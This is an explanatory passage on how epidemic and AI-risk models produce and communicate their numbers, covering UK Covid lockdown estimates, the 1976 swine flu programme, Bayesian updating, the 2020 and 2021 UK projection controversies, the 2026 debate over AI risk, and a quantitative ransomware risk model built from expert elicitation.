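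Other methods also tend to find a smaller role for lockdown orders. Brauner and colleagues, in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, used data from 41 countries and found that closing schools and universities, closing high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people each did more than stay-at-home orders. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, because "lockdown" can mean the whole package of measures or only the stay-at-home order added to the others. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on US data and found that methods that did not compare places with and without a measure tended to overestimate its effect, because people were changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time.

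*Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, a study of Europe's second wave, proposes the strict standard that estimates highly sensitive to modelling assumptions should not guide policy. Its authors varied their own assumptions in 86 ways to see whether their results held. For the first wave, this standard would rule out a precise figure for the effect of lockdown orders, but keep the finding that R fell below 1 in all 11 countries through some mix of orders and voluntary caution. A minister deciding whether to make the rules compulsory needs to know that mix, but estimates of it differ between models.

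Judging whether the measures were worth their cost requires a counterfactual for the cost as well as for the deaths. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) subtracts recorded deaths from the half a million projected in Report 9, which gives at most about 300,000 lives saved in the UK. If each person saved lived ten more years and the measures cost £1 trillion, each year of life gained cost over £300,000, more than ten times the usual limit for approving a drug in Britain. But this calculation attributes the full £1 trillion to the measures, although Wood and colleagues accept that some of the damage would have happened under any response.

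### Locking down a week earlier

In November 2025 Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its findings on how the government had made its decisions. In her statement, *Module 2 Report*, she said the evidence suggested that a lockdown one week before 23 March 2020 would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry's executive summary claimed more firmly that modelling had "established" this.

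The figure came from another Imperial study, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). They fitted a detailed model of homes, hospitals and care homes to English data, then changed the date of the lockdown in the model. Locking down a week earlier reduced the simulated death toll up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model is right, the earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

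In a February 2026 letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the word "established" and pointed out that the executive summary had described the wrong counterfactual. Neil Ferguson, who had given evidence on the model, confirmed to the regulator that the model's counterfactual also had the voluntary measures of 16 March starting a week earlier.

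| | Voluntary measures | Compulsory lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
| What the executive summary described | 16 March | 16 March |
| What the model tested | 9 March | 16 March |

The 23,000 therefore includes the benefit of an extra week of voluntary measures, and moving only the lockdown would probably have saved fewer people. The Inquiry's secretary replied in a letter, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepting that "established" was too definitive. Connah noted that the full report used more careful language and that Hallett had relied on all the evidence, not one model. He also said that the paper had not made the point about the counterfactual clear and that Ferguson's confirmation did not change the position.

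That answer is unsatisfying. Hallett also found that if the voluntary measures had come sooner, a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. An estimate calculated by shifting the timing of both steps together cannot show how much each contributed.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues explicitly moved both steps in a much simpler model in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022). They estimated that confirmed cases were growing by about 21% a day before the measures took effect. Seven days of such growth multiplies cases by 1.21⁷, or about 3.8, so acting a week earlier removes about 74% of them. They estimated that this would have meant 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Two other models they cite gave 28,000 and 30,000.

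All these estimates assume the same measures would have worked as well a week earlier. England recorded its first Covid-19 death on 5 March, and people might have been less willing to stay at home on 9 March than a week later, when the news was worse.

In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model to test another assumption. The original let the trend in people's contact rate change on only 12 dates, which mostly matched government announcements. Wood and Wit replaced this with a smooth curve that could bend at any time to fit the data, and also corrected some inputs. In their version, R was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates, while stressing that lockdowns may still have had an effect.

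If Wood and Wit are right, acting earlier may still have been justified, but the case for compulsion is weaker. Introducing the voluntary measures of 16 March on 9 March would still have saved many lives if those measures made infections fall, but earlier government announcements would have saved fewer if the fall was caused by frightening news from Italy and British hospitals. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not claim that the death toll over the whole pandemic would have been lower.

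### Rerunning Imperial's model

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing a model on the conditions that did occur. For *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (BMJ, 2020), Graeme Ackland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran CovidSim, the code behind Report 9, and compared the results with the first months of the epidemic. They reproduced Report 9's main results, according to Scheuber and van Elsland on Imperial's website, and found that without a vaccine none of the mitigation strategies would keep deaths below 200,000.

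Ackland wrote that with hindsight the model had "proved remarkably accurate", because infections fell during lockdown and rose again afterwards, as it had projected. However, matching the data well required a reproduction number of about 3.5, well above the 2.0 to 2.6 in Report 9. This fits Edeling and colleagues' finding that the simulated epidemic took off too slowly. The Edinburgh test suggests that much of the model's structure was sound but one of its most important inputs was too low.

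Because the runs included the lockdown, critics could not dismiss these results by pointing to the government's change of course, and Imperial's modellers could not have blamed it if the runs had failed. The test only indirectly supports the projection of 510,000 deaths with no response, because the model still had to extrapolate to a Britain in which nobody reacted.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

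A warning can also lead to action that continues after the reason for it has faded. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, a US army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Tests showed that he and several other soldiers had caught a swine virus, which experts thought resembled the 1918 pandemic virus. In March the CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme within two weeks.

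The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the US health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to people. Manufacturers needed to start in the spring to have vaccine ready by autumn, but the government could have waited to decide whether to use it. Officials also never agreed what evidence would make them reconsider, although Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's outside advisers, had asked when they should stop and stockpile the vaccine instead.

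By the end of the summer nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix, even in the southern hemisphere, where it had been winter. Vaccination began in October anyway. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

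Officials could not claim that their programme had prevented a pandemic, because the virus did not spread among the roughly four in five Americans who never had the vaccine. Unlike the Ebola response, this one had barely touched a large group of people.

Sencer later defended the programme by arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. He had a point, since influenza can spread faster than health workers can vaccinate people. This was a reason to make the vaccine and prepare to give it quickly, but it did not require officials to ignore the lack of outbreaks that summer.

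A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the lack of outbreaks elsewhere could have mattered. Suppose that in March officials had put the chance of a pandemic at 10%, and had agreed that a pandemic virus would have a 70% chance of showing up somewhere else by September. If there was no threat, they would almost certainly see no outbreaks elsewhere. After a summer without any, the chance of a pandemic is (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1), or about 3%. A 3% chance of another 1918 might still justify vaccination, but officials who had written down such numbers in March would have had to make that argument again in September.

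### How far evidence should move an estimate

The swine flu calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new AI system would give amateurs serious help with making a biological weapon. Then, in a trial, amateurs who use the system do much better at related laboratory tasks. The regulator judges this result three times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is not, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. The regulator should be much more worried, but should still think the system is probably not dangerous in this way.

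The factor of three is a judgement. An expert who thinks the result is only 1.5 times as likely with a dangerous system would move from 10% to about 14%. Two experts can therefore apply the rule correctly to the same trial and still disagree. A second, independent result as strong as the first would raise the regulator's 25% to 50%. But a second trial with the same tasks and similar volunteers would partly repeat the first, so it should count for less.

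A year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. Suppose another regulator is evenly split between two views, that the risk of a major AI-assisted attack is 1% a year and that it is 10% a year. A year passes with no attack. The chance of this was 99% on the lower view and 90% on the higher one, so the probability of the higher view becomes

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 23 years without an attack to lower the probability that the higher view is correct from 50% to 10%. A single attack in the first year would raise it to 91%. Someone who calls the warning a false alarm after one or two quiet years is therefore greatly overestimating the strength of that evidence.

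If the regulator has acted on the warning, a quiet year is even weaker evidence. Suppose safeguards cut the risk by nine-tenths, to 0.1% a year on the lower view and 1% on the higher. A quiet year then lowers the probability that the higher view is right only from 50% to 49.8%. It doesn't prove that the safeguards worked, as the developer might claim, or that they were unnecessary, as critics might.

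More frequent events, such as serious attempts that the safeguards blocked, are better evidence. If the higher view implies about ten such attempts a year and the lower view about one, and the developer detects three in a year, the probability of the higher view falls from 50% to about 11%. This assumes the developer detects nearly all the attempts. If it detects only a third of them, three detections are roughly the number expected under the higher view.

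## How projections are communicated, misread and politicized

The public may hear a projection as a single number even when the modelling group has stated every condition and range. Projections usually reach the public through advisers, ministers and journalists, who may leave these out. An adviser may have only a few minutes to explain the projection, and a minister may have a decision to defend.

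### 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England. Just before he spoke, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, showed a slide with four projections of daily deaths over the winter. The highest peaked at more than 4,000 a day, about four times the April peak.

Four academic groups had produced the curves between 9 and 19 October, according to SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020). They were helping the government prepare a new reasonable worst case, so they assumed a bad winter in which the reproduction number, R, started at 1.3 to 1.5, transmission rose by about 10% in the colder months, and the government added no measures to those in place in early October. The groups therefore left out the regional "tier" restrictions that began on 14 October.

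The projected peak of 4,000 deaths a day came from a model by Cambridge University and Public Health England. Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* gives the other peaks as 2,700, 2,000 and 1,900. SPI-M-O summarized them as about 2,000 a day and considered the results suitable only for qualitative use. It recommended its six-week projections for numerical estimates.

The assumption about R was also out of date by the time of the briefing. As Reaction points out, the previous slide showed that R had fallen to between 1.1 and 1.3. Ignoring immunity, ten rounds of transmission multiply new infections by about 29 at an R of 1.4, but by only about 6 at an R of 1.2.

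| Stage | What people saw or heard | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling groups, 9–19 October | Four curves for worst-case planning, with R at 1.3 to 1.5 and no tiers | |
| Vallance's slide, 31 October | Four curves of deaths "if no changes in policy or behaviour" | The value of R and the absence of tiers |
| Johnson's speech, minutes later | Deaths could reach "several thousand a day" unless the government acted | The differences between the curves |
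| Press and MPs, the following days | 4,000 deaths a day | The three lower curves and often the condition |

The slide, published in the UK Government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020), carried the warning "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS". Three days after the press conference, Vallance told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he had described the curves as two-week-old scenarios for worst-case planning, and that he regretted it if this had not come across. An MP replied that most people who see a graph showing 4,000 deaths a day will remember that number.

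*Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Johnson, 2020) also kept the condition "unless we act" but changed its meaning. In the speech, not acting meant keeping the tiers and adding nothing, while the modelling had assumed no tiers. A listener could easily have concluded that 4,000 deaths a day was possible even with the tiers in place, a scenario the groups had not modelled.

*SAGE models overestimation of deaths* (Howdon and Heneghan, 2020) compared the projected curves with the death count for 1 November. The highest curve implied about 1,000 deaths that day and the next highest about 486, while actual deaths were averaging just over 200 a day. The two lowest curves, at 266 and 234, were close. By 28 October, a Cambridge unit's weekly update projected only 241 deaths for 5 November, so the curve officials showed the public was already higher than the same university's newer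 projection.

The government had a better argument for acting, based on recent hospital data. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the committee that much of his advice did not depend on long-range modelling. Hospitals in England had 536 Covid patients on 7 September and more than 10,000 eight weeks later, on the day of the hearing. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown at the Downing Street press conference*, Neil Ferguson said that admissions were still doubling every 17 days despite the tiered restrictions. If deaths did the same, they would rise from about 250 a day to 1,000, roughly the April peak, in 34 days.

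The six-week projections supported the same conclusion, but the Independent's *Coronavirus* article reported that officials had found an error in the chart and cut its upper figure for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000. The correction barely weakened the case for restrictions, but it made the whole briefing look unreliable because it came days after the row over the 4,000 figure.

### The statistics regulator's response

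On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, criticized the briefing in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*. Officials had released the sources for the slides three days after showing them, and Johnson had cited the government's reasonable worst case, whose data and assumptions were not public. The regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to Vallance in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19* that governments should publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time as they refer to it in public.

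In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) replied that his advisory group had published more than 400 documents, and that delays occurred because his office did not own the data. He had earlier told MPs that he could not publish the worst-case scenario because it belonged to a Cabinet Office unit. Each body could therefore support openness while waiting for another to publish.

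Publishing everything on the Saturday would have let outsiders see that evening that the curves excluded the tiers, and check the curves against the death count, though the 4,000 figure would probably still have made the headlines. Instead, Howdon and Heneghan had to use chart-reading software to estimate the values from an image of the slide while Parliament was preparing to vote on the lockdown.

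### The Omicron scenarios

A year later, SPI-M-O labelled its scenarios much more carefully but still ended up in a bitter argument. In December 2021, the Omicron variant was doubling about every two days in England. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) summarised modelling by groups at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick.

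| Measures in England | Peak hospital admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan B", the rules already in place | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Restrictions like those of April 2021 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Restrictions like those of March 2021 | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

The government more or less kept to Plan B, and deaths peaked at about 285 a day, according to figures an MP put to Graham Medley, the modelling committee's chair, at a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing in March 2022. That is less than half the bottom of the Plan B range. The scenario's main policy condition was met, so the usual defence, that a scenario's conditions did not come about, is weak here.

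Medley gave several reasons for the miss, including an unexpectedly large change in public behaviour and uncertainty about the effect of booster vaccines. Another was the generation time, the gap between one infection and the next. Modellers can see how fast cases grow and use the generation time to work out R. In the simplest version,

R = e^(growth rate × generation time)

SPI-M-O put Omicron's growth rate at about 0.4 a day. At that rate, R would be about 7.4 if the generation time were five days, but only about 3.3 if it were three days, and the wave would be much easier to slow. The modellers said that Omicron's generation time was not yet known and assumed it was the same as the earlier Delta variant's, but it turned out to be shorter.

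The public argument was mostly about severity. In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, reported that JP Morgan had noticed that LSHTM assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta. The bank calculated that if the virus were milder, Covid patients would fill only a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier. Nelson asked Medley why the scenarios left this out. Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model", and added that decision makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Nelson thought this suggested that officials had ordered worst cases. spiked's *beware the modellers bearing bad news* (2021) repeated the claim that nobody had asked the modellers to consider a milder Omicron.

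Nelson was right about LSHTM's model but wrong about the modelling as a whole. According to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), Warwick had tried severities down to 10% of Delta's, and the table of 15 December used its runs at 20% and 50%. Even at 20%, Warwick projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day. Lower severity therefore led to manageable numbers in JP Morgan's version of LSHTM's model but not in Warwick's model, so the projections depended on more than severity.

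However, SPI-M-O did not publish that explanation until 23 December, five days after the table. The table listed severity as an uncertainty but gave no values, so Nelson could not have known which values the modellers had used. Medley and five colleagues replied in The Spectator Australia's *SPI-M modellers* (2021) that some groups had included a milder virus and that the government had seen the best cases as well as the worst. Sam Freedman, in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, called the row an unfortunate misunderstanding but thought Medley's tweets had invited it.

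Medley told MPs in March, "We are not told what to model." This is compatible with his tweet if officials chose the questions and modellers chose the assumptions, as when the government asked about hospital admissions because they worried it most. But he also said the worst thing for him would be ministers asking why nobody had warned them how bad things could get. A modeller with that fear will take more care over the top of a range than the bottom, even if nobody has asked for pessimism.

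MPs also pressed Medley on probabilities. One pointed out that a government can prepare for a 1-in-20 event but not for every 1-in-10,000 event. Medley said his committee deliberately gave no probabilities, for the same reasons that it did not make forecasts. But he accepted that experts could have supplied rough probabilities for the virus's properties if there had been time. Uncertainty about government policy would not have prevented this, because the table already had a separate row for each policy. Without probabilities, a minister looking at the Plan B row could not tell whether 600 deaths a day was more plausible than 6,000.

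SPI-M-O's statement of 15 December did contain some forecasts, including that infections were "almost certain" to peak well above the level of January 2021, and they did. The Office for National Statistics later estimated that about one in 15 people in England had the virus in early January 2022, up from about one in 50 a year earlier. But few people remember that forecast, because the argument was about the 6,000 figure. In January 2022 the MP Bob Seely called the use of Covid modelling "a national scandal", according to Plus' *Shining a light on COVID modelling*.

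### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials sometimes leave out ranges because they worry that the public will stop believing the number. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this concern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on a national sample and one on the BBC News website. Participants read a short text containing a figure on a subject such as migration or global warming. The figure appeared alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal hedge, such as a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

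People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. Psychologists usually call an effect small if it moves the average by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which leaves the two groups' answers overlapping by about 92%. A range probably reduces trust less than a verbal hedge because it shows how far off the figure might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess.

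Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans for *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). They varied how they described the uncertainty in Covid-19 projections and which politicians criticised the science, then measured trust in science and support for science-based policies. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down raised support at first, but that gain could shrink or turn into a loss of trust when the projections later changed.

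Criticism from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans. One plausible reason is that Americans in 2020 expected Republicans to attack Covid models, so a Democrat who did so seemed to have noticed a real fault.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Neither supports the fear that any mention of uncertainty destroys trust, and both show that wording matters. Van der Bles and colleagues mostly attached a brief range or hedge to an official figure, while Kreps and Kriner asked about projections that politicians were already disputing. The safest reading is that communicators should give a numerical range at the start, without dwelling on the model's flaws, and should not hide uncertainty that later revisions will expose.

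Survey experiments record what people report just after reading a text, which may not predict whether they will stay at home. They cannot show how trust changes over months of briefings, corrections and hostile headlines. The participants also saw the range of projections, whereas most people who heard about 4,000 deaths a day never saw the other three curves. Increased trust is a good result only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

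A chart can hide uncertainty even when it shows a range. Suppose half of a model's runs peak at 2,000 intensive care patients in December and the other half at 2,000 in February, with few patients in between. The average curve never goes much above 1,000, although every run reaches 2,000. McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, found a milder version of this in their own work. Two policies had very similar median curves, but with 1,500 beds available, demand exceeded capacity in 50% of the runs under one policy and 70% under the other. They recommend showing decision makers such percentages directly, and training specialists to help modellers present results.

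### Why "likely" means different things

Many advisory bodies use fixed verbal scales to avoid false precision and vague hedging. SPI-M-O used one from British intelligence analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has its own.

| SPI-M-O's term | Meaning | Nearest IPCC term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
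| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the British scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. One with a 5% chance is "unlikely" for the IPCC but a "remote chance" for SPI-M-O. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

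In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how people understood the IPCC's probability terms, using 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. An earlier American study by Budescu and colleagues found that readers' interpretations differed greatly from the official meanings even when they had the scale defining the terms in front of them.

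People already have their own sense of words like "likely", and a definition in an annex does not easily replace it. A "likely" shower and a "likely" earthquake can suggest different probabilities because readers start with different ideas of how common each is. Wording can also change the advice people hear. "There is some chance of a leak" and "a leak is unlikely" could both describe a 15% chance, but the first sounds like a reason to call a plumber and the second like a reason not to.

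Budescu and colleagues found that readers in all their samples came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the numerical range beside the probability term. This is easy to do, but it does not help when the experts have no range to give. In that case, a precise-looking range could mislead people more than the term alone.

### Three things people call politicization

In both British cases, critics accused the government or its modellers of politicizing the science. That charge can mean quoting selectively, commissioning a model to fit a decision, or using a model to avoid taking responsibility for a value judgement.

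Selective quotation is the easiest misuse to prove, because anyone can compare the quotation with the original. Ministers and newspapers that repeated only the highest of four curves were quoting selectively, whether or not they meant to. Critics did the same when they used the highest curve to dismiss all four, although two were close to the death count. Publishing each projection with its conditions makes both kinds of selective quotation easier to catch.

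The charge that a model was commissioned to fit a decision is more serious and needs more evidence. Former prime minister Theresa May raised it in November 2020 when she asked whether "figures are chosen to support the policy", as City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported. The dates count against her suspicion about the 4,000 figure, because modellers produced it for winter planning at least twelve days before Johnson announced the lockdown. Officials later reused it to justify the policy, which is a fault in presentation.

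Governments also normally specify what they want modelled. SPI-M-O's *update on reasonable worst case scenarios* openly records that the Cabinet Office had commissioned the assumptions behind the 2020 worst case. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023) describes how officials and modellers in that state designed scenarios together. During an outbreak in May 2021 they compared keeping the lockdown with four degrees of reopening, and the government then partly reopened. Several of the team worked for the state's health department, so they were not neutral judges of the arrangement, but the comparison included options that could have embarrassed a government set on lockdown. Real evidence that modelling was commissioned to fit a decision would be that an official rejected unwelcome model runs or picked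 an assumption because of the answer it gave.

Policymakers can use a model to avoid taking responsibility for a value judgement even when every number is accurate. Johnson said in his October speech that no responsible prime minister could ignore the figures and that there was "no alternative". Projections of deaths cannot establish that, because someone has to weigh those deaths against lost jobs, missed schooling and loneliness. Johnson mentioned some of these harms but did not say how he had weighed them. The committee's chair observed that it is very hard for a minister to reject advice about hospitals running out of beds. Whitty insisted that elected ministers should make such decisions and that his advice was only part of the evidence.

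The public could not see the other strands. When an MP asked for the economic analysis, Vallance said it belonged in the Cabinet Office and that he could not arrange its publication. Voters therefore had detailed numbers for one side of the decision and very little for the other.

Modellers make value judgements too. Thorén and Gerlee point to what philosophers call inductive risk, the idea that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A modeller who includes a barely plausible worst case because missing it would be terrible has made such a judgement. It may be a good one, but officials need to know about it so that they do not unknowingly add a second margin of caution.

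### The argument over AI risk in 2026

American politicians and AI developers spent much of autumn 2026 arguing about one another's motives. On 14 September President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Estimates of that risk depend heavily on judgement, so a president can fairly doubt the high ones. But showing that an estimate is weak does not show that the people who made it are lying, which is what "hoax" implies.

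Trump later took a position that is easier to debate. In *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters (November 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This is an explicit value judgement about how much competitive position to give up for safety, so an opponent can dispute it without proving a particular probability of disaster.

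The other charge, from Trump adviser David Sacks, was "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that he was describing a law proposed by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei set out the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing for the most advanced developers, let the government block risky training, and make those developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

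Sacks has a point about incentives. If the required assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% at a rival with $200 million. Established companies in many industries have supported rules that they could afford and newcomers could not. But Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic too, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leading company most. Whether the law would protect incumbents depends on details like which developers it covers and who pays for the testing. Even if it did, the risk from AI could still be real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

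Developers have commercial reasons to give both high and low risk estimates. A high estimate makes the technology sound powerful to investors and helps justify rules that may burden competitors. A low one helps a company release a product on time, spend less on safeguards and reassure customers. The same company can want a high estimate for AI in general, or for a rival's freely downloadable model, and a low one for its own safeguarded product.

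This makes it hard to judge an estimate by asking who benefits. People usually find a statement more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest, which may be why criticism from Democrats carried extra weight in Kreps and Kriner's experiments. But outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI developer's warning of disaster goes against its interest, because the warning may be an admission or a form of advertising.

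AI risk estimates can be politicized in three ways without anyone inventing a number. A campaigner can quote the highest estimate from a survey of experts, or a lobbyist the lowest. A developer can commission a study of only the attacks that its safeguards stop. An official can announce that a model's risk is "acceptable" as if the modellers had settled what the public should accept. Independent review would help with the first two. If a developer presents a low estimate for its own product and a high one for a rival's, a regulator can ask for both from the same model, so that any difference has to come from an assumption that someone else can check.

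## How AI risk models produce their numbers

Some AI risk modellers map the stages by which a harm could come about, assign a number to each stage, and combine the numbers into an overall estimate. Others ask experts, forecasters or AI systems for the probability of the harm itself. Both approaches rely on judgement, but the first shows each judgement separately, so a critic can change one and see how the overall estimate changes.

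SaferAI builds its estimates from parts. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the harm without AI, which serves as a baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each level of the indicators would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

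### A ransomware scenario

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They kept only attacks they expected AI to help with, so an average across the nine would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into the networks of firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, lock their files and demand a ransom.

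The baseline depends on how many such groups exist, which nobody counts. The team started from a rough figure of 700 criminal partners of ransomware businesses and estimated that about 200 were groups of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both copy and lock data, and that 29% of those break in as the scenario describes, which leaves about 10 groups.

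The team got its range of 1 to 40 groups by setting several of these shares all low or all high. Hine criticised the planners of the 2009 swine flu worst case for doing the same, because several inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once. But the team kept the figure of 700 fixed, so the range does not reflect the uncertainty in one of the shakiest inputs.

They put the number of attempts at 200 per group per year, a compromise between 150 from a calculation of how much work ten people can do and 350 from historical data. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, such as entering the network and spreading across it, with chances of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplying the nine chances gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery and $165,000 is the average ransom, counting the 70% of victims who pay nothing. With the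 cost rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team checked this against what criminals seem to earn. The model implies that each group member makes about $210,000 a year in ransoms, before costs. If every ransomware criminal earned at that rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, fairly close to one 2024 estimate of $813 million. This check would catch a twentyfold error but could easily miss a twofold one. It also tests only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated harm.

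The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of AI skill. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured an AI system's skill by the hardest task it could solve. In October 2025, the best published results were 55% of tasks solved on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

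The next step was expert elicitation. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten parameters at each of five levels of task difficulty, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave final estimates. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

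Each expert gave fifty sets of estimates, which took so long that the team used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the team also prompted an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

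Finally, the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. This treats the experts as competing theories, so disagreement between them widens the final range instead of averaging out. The table shows the results from 100,000 runs with the AI-simulated experts, along with those experts' most likely value for each quantity.

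| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success (product of the steps) | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost of each success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| Yearly harm, by multiplying the rows above | about $100m | about $260m | about $590m |
| Yearly harm, 90% range from the simulation | – | $9m to $1.7bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

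Multiplying the most likely values gives a baseline total of $102 million. The simulation's most likely total for the best AI of October 2025 was almost the same, at $103 million, but that figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so comparing the two understates AI's effect. Multiplying the most likely values in both cases shows an increase of about two and a half times.

The human experts expected far larger increases than the AI-simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In the table, moving from the best AI of 2025 to one that solves every task multiplies the harm by only about 2.3. The estimates can therefore depend more on who answers the questions than on how capable the AI is.

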